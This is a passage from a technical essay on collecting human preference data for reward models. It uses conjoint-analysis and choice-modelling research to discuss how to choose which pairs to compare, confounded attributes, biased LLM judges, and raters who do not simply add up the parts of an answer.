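| Figure, source | Caution | 1.5 |
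| Figure | Caution, source | 0.5 |

Using all four pairs equally often satisfies the first three principles exactly, but raters will find the first pair trivially easy. Using only the last pair gives the best utility balance, but only one equation for three unknowns. Any mix between these two puts the figure in the response opposite the caution and the source more often than in the same response as them, which breaks orthogonality. Computing the determinant is one way to decide how much of each principle to give up.

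According to Hauser and Toubia, Huber and Zwerina's method of swapping and relabelling levels turned an orthogonal design with no balanced pairs into one with 11 of its 15 pairs balanced, and raised efficiency by 33 percent. Balancing all 15 would have gone too far, because if every pair is an exact tie, the choices can show that a figure is worth as much as two cautions, but not how large either worth is compared with the noise.

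When an attribute varies by degree, the most informative difference between two responses can be quite large. Suppose every hundred extra words add one point of utility. The information a comparison gives about the value of length is the squared difference in length, in hundreds of words, times p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who prefer the longer answer. It is 0.20 for a difference of 100 words, 0.44 for 240 and 0.17 for 500. It peaks at about 240 words, where p is 0.92.

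The same arithmetic applies to raters. Liu and colleagues multiply the utilities by a number β that is higher for a more reliable rater, so a label carries β² p(1 − p) d dᵀ of information. For two answers one point apart, a rater with a β of 2.4 is more informative than one with a β of 5, who almost always picks the better answer and so reveals little about the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable rater is not always the best to ask, and propose choosing the pair and the rater together.

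A designer who wants utility balance needs estimates of the part-worths before the study is over, and the obvious way to get them is from the answers collected so far. Hauser and Toubia found that choosing questions this way can bias the final estimates. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a popular commercial program, asked people to rate how strongly they preferred one profile to another, and picked each new pair to be as close in estimated utility as possible. In a simulation of 1,000 identical respondents, its questions led to estimates that were 18 percent too high for the smallest of ten part-worths and 12 percent too high for the largest. The cause is a winner's curse, in which the pair that looks most evenly matched out of many candidates usually looks that way partly because of errors in earlier answers. The respondent then states a stronger preference than predicted, and the estimates rise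 to fit it.

Hauser and Toubia found no such bias in an adaptive method that asked for plain choices instead of ratings. So when a developer uses the current reward model to pick pairs, the bias is a greater risk if raters also mark how much better the winner was.

### Attributes that travel together

When a chatbot writes two answers to the same question, its habits determine how they differ. Answers that follow the user's instructions closely also tend to be accurate, and long answers tend to be thorough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use the theory of causal inference to ask when such data can still show what raters would choose if the attributes came apart. They treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the label as the outcome. Four assumptions are sufficient:

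- Consistency: the recorded label is the one this rater would give to this pair.
- Unconfoundedness: which pairs a rater sees is unrelated to what that rater would prefer.
- Latent sufficiency: the text affects the reward only through some list of features of the prompt and the response.
- Latent positivity: every combination of those features, in the prompt and in both responses, has some chance of occurring.

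"Latent" here means that nobody has labelled the features. The usual version of positivity would require every possible text to have some chance of being shown to a rater, and no dataset comes close to covering them all. With a list of features, a developer can predict the choice between two new responses from labels on other responses with the same features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker conditions may be enough in practice, especially with data from several different sources.

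In a conjoint survey, the researcher writes the list of attributes and draws their values at random. The random draw makes the average marginal component effect (AMCE) easy to estimate, and it also secures unconfoundedness and positivity. With ordinary preference data, the researcher has to assume that the list of attributes is adequate and that unconfoundedness and positivity hold, which depends on how the language model and its users behave.

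The list must include features of the prompt, even though both responses share them. The best length is shorter for a summary than for a story, so a dataset with only short summaries and long stories doesn't show how raters would judge a long summary.

#### Truthfulness and following instructions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when positivity nearly fails. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities, and invented a rater who always picked the response with the higher weighted score, with a weight of ¼ on truthfulness and ¾ on instruction-following. From these choices they built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. The correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following was 0 in the first set and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the others. They trained a reward model on each set,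 using the rater's choices but not the scores, and tested it on two kinds of new pairs.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Correlation has little effect on accuracy in the middle column, but accuracy falls by almost seven points down the last column, which covers pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. These pairs are harder even for the model trained on uncorrelated data, which explains some of the gap between the columns but not the decline down the last one. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset as it is.

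Only pairs in which the two qualities conflict show how this rater weighs one against the other, because a response that is better on both wins under any positive weights. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. It is 50 percent at a correlation of zero, 30 percent at 0.6 and 14 percent at 0.9. For noisy raters, a Fisher information calculation that leaves aside the p(1 − p) weights shows that a correlation of ρ multiplies the number of labels needed for a given precision by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.6 at 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.9. At a correlation of exactly 1, no number of labels is enough. At lower correlations, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the part-worths are still identified, and the difficulty is a shortage of data.

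#### Users who write their own prompts

Many companies collect preferences during conversations by showing users two answers to a question they have asked and letting them pick one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this threatens unconfoundedness, because the person who chooses the question also judges the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, get answers full of technical terms and may like such terms more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward technical terms in answers on those topics, whoever is asking.

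Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied the problem with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In one half, raters wrote ordinary requests and judged which response was more helpful. In the other half, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which response was more harmless. Other researchers had since added artificial labels to each half for the opposite goal, so the data also covered mismatched cases, such as a rater who cares about helpfulness judging responses to a harmful request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the share of the 30,000 training examples in which the rater's goal matched the kind of prompt. Every reward model received the goal as an input.

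They compared three designs. The first fed the goal into the same network as the text. The second had a shared network for the text and a separate output for each goal. The third added a penalty that discouraged the shared network from encoding the rater's goal, so that it would not use the type of prompt as a substitute for the goal. The table gives each design's accuracy on mismatched test cases.

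| Share of matched cases in training | Basic model | Separate outputs | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs help as long as the training data contain some mismatched cases. When there are none, as in the original dataset, all three models perform close to chance on mismatched cases, and the most elaborate one does slightly worse than the basic one. Yet this same training condition gave the model with the penalty its best accuracy on matched cases, 68.4 percent, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

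Real datasets rarely record what the user was trying to achieve, so the problem was easier in the experiment than it is in practice. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this kind of confounding, though raters may still differ in taste, which a later section covers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that changes to the architecture can help only to a limited extent, and they call for data in which researchers deliberately vary the features of responses.

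### Changing one part at a time

The most direct intervention is to take an answer, change one part and ask raters to compare the two versions. If the versions differ only in the caution, d has a single nonzero entry, and the log odds equal the worth of the caution in that answer. This result doesn't assume that the parts add up, so it is correct even if the caution interacts with the rest of the answer, but it may not hold for a different answer.

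But single edits use labels inefficiently. Suppose there are four parts, each with a part-worth near zero. If a developer divides N labels equally among four kinds of single edit, each part-worth estimate has a variance of 16/N. If all four parts vary in every pair without being correlated, the variance is 4/N, because every label contributes to every estimate. The second approach needs a quarter of the labels for the same precision, but its estimates depend on the additive model. Its advantage shrinks when part-worths are large, because pairs that differ in many parts often have an obvious winner.

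An edit seldom changes only one part of a response. Deleting a caution also shortens the answer, and a language model that rewrites an answer in a warmer tone may also correct the spelling or drop a detail.

In *RATE* (2025, first released in 2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues devised a way to cancel some of these side effects. They wanted to measure how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute such as sentiment or helpfulness. Comparing average scores for responses with and without the attribute doesn't measure this, because negative reviews, for example, may also contain more typos. So they told GPT-4o to rewrite each response, changing only the attribute. GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos too, whatever it was supposed to change.

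Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a warm tone and subtracts 0.5 for typos. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Original, with typos | Rewrite, typos fixed | Rewrite of the rewrite | Original and rewrite compared | Two rewrites compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original is warm | 0.5 | 0 (plain) | 1 (warm) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original is plain | −0.5 | 1 (warm) | 0 (plain) | 1.5 | 1 |

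Comparing the original with its rewrite makes warmth seem worth 0.5 in one case and 1.5 in the other, because the rewrite also removes the typos. RATE adds a second rewrite that restores the original tone, then compares the two rewritten versions. Neither version has typos, so the comparison gives the correct value of 1 in both cases.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. The side effects must have the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute, and they must not interact with the attribute in their effect on the score. They present these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer. The first assumption is plausible for typos, but it fails for length when the edit adds or removes a sentence, because adding one always makes the answer longer and removing one always makes it shorter. A more capable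 rewriter can leave the spelling alone, but it can't add a caution without making the answer longer unless it cuts or compresses something else.

The second rewrite also helps check whether the first changed only the sentiment. If it did, changing the sentiment back should restore the original distribution of scores. When Reber and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF responses, the distribution shifted, so something else had changed. They also warn that the effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it can differ substantially from the effect of removing it from responses that have it. The wording of the instruction also matters, because "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" define two different attributes.

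RATE measures the preferences of a reward model, which can score any number of rewrites cheaply. A developer could show the same pairs of rewrites to human raters to learn what people value, but would have to pay for every label.

#### Combinations that don't occur naturally

Some attributes are so closely linked that separating them produces strange text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and conciseness. Complete answers are rarely very short, and for a complicated question, a very short complete answer may not exist. Positivity then fails because of the subject matter, and collecting more responses, even from a better model, won't restore it.

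In other cases the combination is possible but adds a feature that the other answers lack. To separate the worth of a source from the worth of a correct figure, a developer needs some answers that cite a source for a wrong figure, such as "The US Department of Agriculture says that cooked chicken keeps for two weeks." A rater who knows the figure is wrong may penalize this answer for false attribution, which is a separate fault from the wrong figure and doesn't occur in the other answers. The estimated worth of a source would then include that penalty.

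The candidate surveys had a similar difficulty with their pro-choice Republicans, but a table can present an odd combination without comment, whereas running text has to connect the parts. If a language model adds an explanation to connect them, the explanation also varies between responses. Without one, the answer reads badly, and raters may mark it down for that. A developer can leave out the combinations that make no sense, but the estimates for the attributes involved will then be less precise.

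### Choosing pairs from a pool

Developers can also leave the responses unchanged and choose which ones to compare. A language model can write many answers to a prompt for less than it costs to have a person judge one pair. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating a large pool and sending only the most informative pairs to raters. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model.

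Their criterion differs from D-optimality in what it tries to make precise. Some errors in the estimated parameters hardly change what the policy writes, so there is little point in spending labels on them. They choose the pairs that minimize

trace(I · Σ⁻¹)

Here Σ is the average of g gᵀ over the chosen pairs, where g measures how much the predicted log odds change with each parameter and takes the place of d. The matrix I measures how strongly the policy's behaviour changes with each parameter, and the trace is the sum of the product's diagonal entries. They prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels. They also prove that no other estimation method can achieve an average shortfall, over the possible true parameters, below a smaller constant times the same quantity.

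The proof requires candidate responses that differ in every direction that matters. If a model writes eight near-copies of one answer, choosing among them will not help. The best design also depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in advance, so Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead. Their Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which affects only the constants in their bounds. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier designs for the same omission, because a design that ignores how lopsided each choice will be is not guaranteed to be optimal. But before collecting any labels, a developer has little basis for predicting which choices will be lopsided.

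In simulations where the theory's assumptions hold, the plug-in design did almost as well as a design that used the true parameters, and both did better than choosing pairs uniformly at random. Comparing the responses that the starting model is most likely to write worked badly and hardly improved with more labels.

Han and colleagues then trained real language models, though small and old ones. Using GPT-2-large and film reviews, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts to label in one test, and one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts in another. In both tests, the resulting policy balanced positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model better than a policy trained on an arbitrary selection. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, they chose half or 60 percent of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. As judge, GPT-4.1 picked the resulting policy's answers over the dataset's preferred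 answers more often than it picked those of a policy trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. These tests show an advantage over arbitrary selection but include no comparison with a D-optimal design.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison. It considers a developer with a few human labels and many cheaper ones from a language model judge, whose preferences may differ systematically from people's. Suppose the judge favors long answers more than people do. When the correct answer is also the longer one, the judge could have chosen it for either reason. Once the developer allows for this bias, such a pair provides much less information about correctness than it first appeared to.

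Du and colleagues' method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), models the judge's log odds as the human log odds plus a bias term and estimates the two together. It counts only the information about human preferences that remains after adjusting for the bias. With a single reward feature and a single bias feature, the remaining fraction is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two features in the chosen pairs. Du and colleagues then give more weight to the errors that would change the policy, as Han and colleagues do.

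They tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The tests used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, with 17 different judges. Each rule for choosing which pairs the judge labeled started from the same model. The regret in the table measures how far the resulting policy was from one based on a separate, larger set of human votes, and the accuracy is for predicting human votes the model had not seen.

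| Rule for choosing pairs | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 59 percent lower than that of random choice and 19 percent lower than that of the D-optimal design. But it made only five more correct predictions per 10,000 comparisons than random choice, and eight more than the D-optimal design. The D-optimal design had half the regret of random choice but was slightly less accurate.

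The accuracy and regret figures can both be right. Accuracy changes only when a model reverses its ranking of two responses, and a small improvement in the weights does this only when their scores are nearly equal, where human votes are close to random anyway. The policy also depends on the sizes of the scores, so it can change even when accuracy does not. But the regret compares each policy with another estimate from the same kind of simple model, which described responses by only two numbers for each judge. A lower regret therefore means that the method got closer to what this simple model would have learned from more human votes. The table gives little reason to expect that people would notice the difference in the answers.

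The entropy rule picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, which is utility balance without the other three principles. It did worse than collecting no new labels. NAOD can also lose its advantage when there are few past labels from which to learn the form of the judge's bias. In a simulation of this case by Du and colleagues, NAOD had higher regret than a simpler design that ignored the bias when choosing pairs.

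### Better pairs and the rewards of spans

These designs estimate parameters that describe whole responses. A perfect design with unlimited labels would determine those parameters exactly, and therefore the difference in score between any two responses to a prompt, but it would not show how to divide either response's score among its sentences.

If rewards may depend on all the preceding text, comparing complete responses cannot fully determine them, whichever responses are chosen. Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing any predicted choice, so the labels carry no information about it. An information matrix with a row for each such reward therefore has a determinant of zero under every design, including the D-optimal one.

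Edited pairs come closer to what a developer would want for spans, because they measure how much utility an answer loses when a given sentence is removed. But a developer who used these losses as rewards would count the interaction between a premise and its conclusion twice.

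## Do raters add up the parts?

Even with the best choice of pairs, the estimated part-worths are correct only if raters judge the way the model assumes. The additive logit model assumes that a rater takes in every part of both answers, weighs each one and usually picks the answer with the higher total. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on commuters, voters and people watching simulated vehicles, and much less on people reading chatbot answers.

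### Parts that raters ignore

Choice researchers call it attribute non-attendance when someone chooses without considering one of the attributes. They can ask people which attributes they ignored, or infer this from the choices with a latent class model. The simplest version estimates an attribute's coefficient for one group of respondents, fixes it at zero for another, and estimates the size of each group from the choices.

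*Investigating attribute non-attendance and its consequences in choice experiments* (Lagarde, 2012) applied latent class models to choices made by health workers in Ghana. It estimated that fewer than 3 percent of them considered every attribute, according to its abstract.

*It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) argues that the simple model lumps together people who ignore an attribute and people who care about it only a little. In the first study, 368 British commuters each made ten choices among three trips. Under the simple model, an estimated 44 percent ignored the fare. When the researchers estimated this group's fare coefficient instead of fixing it at zero, it was small but clearly different from zero. They then let sensitivity vary continuously among the people who did pay attention to the fare, and the estimated share who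 ignored it fell to zero. A second study of 996 rail commuters showed a similar but weaker pattern.

| Study and attribute | Share ignoring it, simple model | Share ignoring it, varied tastes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First study: fare | 44% | 0% |
| First study: crowding | 79% | 0% |
| First study: average delay | 81% | 48% |
| Second study: fare | 39% | 16% |
| Second study: free wifi | 94% | 80% |

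*Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports that some respondents ignored an attribute because it didn't affect their utility, so its correct part-worth for them is zero.

If a rater would have cared about a part but never noticed it, a part-worth of zero is wrong. Suppose a source is worth 1 point to every rater who sees it, but raters see it only half the time. The answer with the source wins 62 percent of the time against an otherwise equal answer, so the source's fitted part-worth is 0.47. Raters who always notice the source but care about half as much would produce the same labels. If raters skim the ends of long answers, the fitted penalty for a dangerous last sentence will be too small, and more labels from the same raters won't correct it.

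Tracking what people read could separate the two explanations. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people judging chatbot responses and found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred ones. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses a cheaper method in which annotators uncover the text with their mouse as they read. Annotators who reread responses tended to agree more with one another, while longer reading was associated with less agreement. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots are randomly told to answer in bullet points, to test whether layout changes where people look. But these records show only where someone looked, and a rater can read a caution carefully and still give it no weight.

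### Rejecting any answer with an error

People may also notice every part but combine them by a rule other than adding. Under a cut-off rule, they reject any option that fails some minimum standard. Choice researchers call such rules non-compensatory, because an option's strengths can't make up for the failure.

Suppose a rater rejects any answer about chicken that gets the storage time wrong. If only one of two answers has the error, the rater picks the other 98 percent of the time. If both have it, the rater picks at random. A caution matters only when neither answer has the error, and it is then worth 1 point. Now suppose half of all answers contain the error and half contain a caution, independently, and an analyst fits an additive logit model to a very large number of this rater's choices. The best fit gives the error a penalty of 3.9 and the caution a part-worth of 0.44.

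| Pair | How often the rater picks the first answer | Additive model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct; only the first has a caution | 73% | 61% |
| Both wrong; only the first has a caution | 50% | 61% |
| First correct, second wrong; neither has a caution | 98% | 98% |
| First correct without a caution, second wrong with one | 98% | 97% |

The penalty is rightly large, but its size mostly reflects how often the rater slips rather than how bad the error is. A rater who slipped 1 percent of the time would produce a penalty of about 4.6, and for one who never slipped it would grow without limit. The part-worth of the caution is also wrong for every answer, since a caution is worth 1 point in a correct answer and nothing in a wrong one. If only a tenth of the answers contained the error, the same rater's choices would give the caution a part-worth of 0.97.

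An analyst can detect the rule by estimating the caution's part-worth separately in pairs where both answers are correct and in pairs where both are wrong. The two estimates would be the same for a rater who adds up the parts. The test needs enough pairs where both answers are wrong, and a good chatbot rarely writes those.

Lexicographic choice is another non-compensatory rule. The rater compares the answers on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if they tie. If each part is either present or absent, an additive model can predict these choices perfectly. But many sets of part-worths fit equally well, as with any perfectly consistent rater, and their ratios imply trade-offs that this rater never makes.

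### Impressions, position and fatigue

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one attribute raises someone's opinion of another. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of soldiers' physique, intelligence and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible.

Suppose a warm tone is worth 0.3 to a rater in itself, but also makes answers seem more accurate, which adds another 0.5. The fitted part-worth of warmth is then 0.8, which correctly predicts the rater's choices. But a policy rewarded 0.8 for warmth gets 0.5 of that for seeming more accurate. A developer can detect this by changing only the tone of an answer and asking raters how accurate it is.

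Conjoint researchers face a related problem, which Bansak and colleagues call masking, when they leave attributes out. For example, respondents who see a candidate's liberal position on health care may assume the candidate is also liberal on topics the table doesn't mention, so the estimated effect of the health care position includes the effects of those assumed positions.

The order of the attributes can also matter, if people pay more attention to the top of a table. In their survey of imaginary candidates, Bansak and colleagues kept the order of the rows fixed for each respondent but randomized it across respondents, so that no attribute was always at the top. A developer can't shuffle the sentences of an explanation like this without changing the explanation's meaning.

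A developer can, however, randomize which response appears on the left. Suppose raters' habits add 0.5 to the log odds of the left-hand response, so that it wins 62 percent of the time against an equally good one. If the newer model's responses always appear on the left, any feature more common in them will be credited with the effect of being on the left.

Long tables and long surveys could also tire people, who might then settle for whichever option looks good enough. Bansak and colleagues report that online respondents could handle many tasks, and more attributes than the ten in the candidate survey, before the quality of their answers clearly fell. But checking a long technical answer can take many minutes, much longer than the few seconds needed to read a table row.

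A developer can test for fatigue by giving raters their pairs in random order and comparing the part-worths from early and late labels. If fatigue only adds random noise to the choices, all the part-worths shrink in proportion. But if tired raters start to judge by an easy cue such as length, that cue's part-worth rises while others fall, and rescaling can't correct that.

### Choosing differently the second time

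Raters sometimes contradict themselves. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published political science studies, on topics including immigration, housing and climate agreements, with new American respondents. Each respondent made five choices and then saw the first pair again, with the left and right profiles swapped. Respondents picked the same profile both times in 77 percent of cases on average, and the studies ranged from 73.0 to 80.7 percent. None of the 9,472 people in the researchers' surveys reported noticing that a question had been repeated.

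Clayton and colleagues assume that a respondent truly prefers one profile in each pair but reports the other with probability τ (tau). Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If agreement is 75 percent, τ is about 0.15. A model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would then match only 85 percent of their recorded choices.

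These errors don't average out, because each one takes a vote from the preferred profile and gives it to its rival. They shrink the average marginal component effect (AMCE):

observed AMCE = (1 − 2τ) × true AMCE

With 75 percent agreement, a true effect of 14 percentage points appears as about 10. The correction divides the observed effect by 1 − 2τ, where τ is the probability that a person's recorded choice is not the profile they prefer. It assumes these errors are unrelated to which profile people prefer.

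The correction can change comparisons between groups. Suppose an attribute has an observed effect of 10 points among careful respondents, with a τ of 0.05, and 9 points among careless ones, with a τ of 0.2. The corrected effects are 11 and 15 points, so the careless group now has the larger effect. Clayton and colleagues calculated 1,870 differences in AMCEs between groups of respondents. The correction increased about 82 percent of them, reduced 12 percent and reversed 5 percent. For example, it reversed an earlier study's finding that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners.

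Errors of this kind also distort the ratios between part-worths in a logit model. Suppose 73 percent of raters truly prefer an answer with a caution to one without it, and 95 percent prefer one with the correct figure to one without it. The true log odds are 1 and 3. With a τ of 0.15, the observed shares fall to 66 and 82 percent, and the log odds to 0.68 and 1.5. The correct figure then seems worth about twice as much as the caution instead of three times as much.

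The logit model instead predicts that people will be more consistent the further apart two options are in value. Clayton and colleagues looked for several such patterns and found no systematic evidence that agreement depended on how much the profiles differed, except in artificial cases. In one test, respondents judged 48 pairings of news articles. The level of agreement on a pairing in one sample only weakly predicted the level in another (a correlation of 0.23), whereas differences between types of respondent did carry over (0.85).

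Two profiles can differ greatly and still have similar utility, since their strengths may offset each other. So these tests don't refute the logit model, but they do suggest that some errors are lapses that occur even in easy choices. If so, an analyst who assumes that raters are inconsistent only when options are close in value will underestimate the largest part-worths most.

For chatbot answers, a developer could measure τ by showing raters some pairs twice. Clayton and colleagues can also estimate τ from old surveys. They plot how often a person's choices on two tasks agree against the number of attributes that differ between the tasks, then extend the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, the result was close to the direct estimate. Ordinary chatbot data have no list of attributes to count, so repeated pairs are more practical. The developer would also need to test the assumption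 that τ is constant on text, because raters might make more mistakes on long answers, which may also be the answers they prefer.

### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

When people compare sequences of actions, they may judge how good the decisions were instead of adding up the rewards. Knox and colleagues tested this with a simulated delivery van on a grid of 100 squares. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. The van could also gain $1 from a coin, lose $1 at a roadblock, earn $50 at its destination or lose $50 by hitting a sheep.

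The researchers taught online workers these values and let them drive the van. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

In this task, the sum model counts only the money earned within a segment, while the regret model also counts changes in the van's prospects. On held-out choices, the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57 percent (a loss of 0.57), compared with 54 percent for the sum model (0.62) and 50 percent for guessing (0.69). For a given difference in earnings between two segments, people tended to prefer the one that left the van better placed.

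The difference mattered in practice when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues used each model to learn rewards from the human choices, then computed the best route under those rewards. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with roughly 20 to 90 preferences, and both models always did with about 180 or more. These results include a second batch of comparisons that they collected to help the sum model. Without that batch, the sum model led to driving worse than random moves.

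*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes later attempts to make people follow a chosen model in similar grid worlds:

| Intervention | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each segment's sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant shift toward whichever was shown |
| Teaching people to calculate one of them | 10 | Significant shift toward whichever they learned |
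| The same teaching, then a new game with a spaceship | 10 | Significant shift for the sum, none for regret |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small significant shift for the sum, none for regret |

The question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" favored the sum, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" favored regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. The control group for the spaceship game already followed regret fairly closely, which also left less room for improvement.

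When people's choices fit the sum model more closely, the model didn't always learn better rewards from them. In the teaching experiment within a single game, people taught to compare sums did so more consistently than the control group, but the sum model learned worse rewards from their choices. The researchers attribute this to the sum model's failure to identify some rewards, which the section on token rewards explained.

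The two models coincide for complete responses to one prompt, so these experiments don't show that developers misread ordinary chatbot comparisons. They matter more for excerpts and partial conversations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares whole trajectories instead of short segments, partly to limit the harm from a wrong model of preferences. The experiments on wording also suggest that a developer who asks "Which answer is better?" should find out how raters interpret the question.

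### Peaks, endings and unequal weights

Psychologists have found that people also don't add up the moments of an experience when they judge it from memory. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely neglect its length. In a 1993 experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

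A rater who follows the peak-end rule judges an answer by the average of its most extreme sentence and its last. If the sentences are worth 2, 0 and −1 in that order, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Moving the −1 sentence to the middle raises the score to (2 + 0)/2 = 1 but leaves the sum unchanged. An additive model would therefore predict an even split between the two versions, while the peak-end rule would predict that 62 percent of raters prefer the second.

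But this prediction about text comes from research on pain and other experiences. A reader can go back to an earlier sentence, as some annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* did, which isn't possible with a moment of pain.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite Kahneman's work as a reason to give the steps of a sequence unequal weights. Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model with

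w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the learned reward for a step and w is its weight. SPW calculates the weights before learning the rewards. It measures the distance d from each step to the most similar step in an expert's demonstration, and makes the step's weight proportional to e^(−d/T), where T controls how unequal the weights are. The weights in a sequence add up to 1.

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated robot tasks, with one demonstration and 200 artificial preference labels per task. Replacing the plain sum with SPW raised the success rate from 2 to 41 percent on a box-closing task and from 23 to 75 percent on a sweeping task. Another method did slightly better than SPW on two of the eight tasks. In a smaller test with 200 labels from real people, SPW closed the box 56 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a method that used a transformer and no demonstration.

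These results show that an expert demonstration can help a robot learn from few comparisons. They don't show that people weigh steps as SPW does, because the weights come from the demonstration, not from the raters. There were gains even with artificial labels, where no person had judged the sequences.

The weights could also be a poor fit for text. Suppose two sentences of an answer match an expert's exactly, and a third, "If it smells fine, it is still safe", is at a distance of 2. With T = 1, the third sentence gets a weight of only 0.06, but it should count more than all the others for a rater who rejects any answer with dangerous advice. To lower the answer's score by 1 point, the model would have to give that sentence a reward of about −16.

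### Why good predictions don't validate part-worths

A good defense of additive models is that they often predict choices well even when people don't add. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that weighted sums predict well, even with the wrong weights, when more of each attribute consistently pushes a judgment in one direction. The van experiment gives this some support. The sum model described people's choices less well than the regret model did, but with enough data it still led to near-optimal driving.

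The rater who rejects errors shows why this defense doesn't extend to part-worths. In every kind of pair that this rater judged, either the additive model predicts the more likely winner or both answers are equally likely to win, so no model could do better than chance. Its accuracy is therefore as high as any model's could be, even though the value it assigns to the caution is wrong in every answer. A developer would find a discrepancy by checking the predicted probabilities, but not by checking accuracy, the usual measure.

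The mistake matters once a policy writes answers unlike those in the data. The rater never saw an answer with more than one caution. If a reward model adds 0.44 for every caution, it will predict that the rater chooses a wrong answer with twelve cautions over a correct answer with none 78 percent of the time. The rater would still choose the correct answer 98 percent of the time.

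## Whose part-worths does a pooled model recover?

Pooled choices may look non-additive even if every rater adds up part-worths. Suppose a correct storage time is worth 2 points to everyone. Half the raters value a caution at 3 points, while the other half find cautions patronizing and value them at −1, so the average is 1. The table shows how often raters pick the first answer in four kinds of pair. The last column gives the rates predicted by the additive logit model that best fits the pooled choices when all four kinds are equally common.

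| First answer | Second answer | Raters who like cautions | Raters who dislike them | All raters | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Neither | 88% | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Caution | Neither | 95% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Figure, caution | Neither | 99% | 73% | 86% | 88% |
| Figure | Caution | 27% | 95% | 61% | 67% |

The pooled model's part-worths are 1.37 for the figure and 0.64 for the caution. The raters agree about the figure, but its part-worth is still about a third too low. Part-worths would also shrink if the raters agreed about everything and were just noisier, but the model would then still predict every row correctly. Because these raters disagree, no set of part-worths can predict every row correctly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent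 a mixture of different Bradley–Terry raters.

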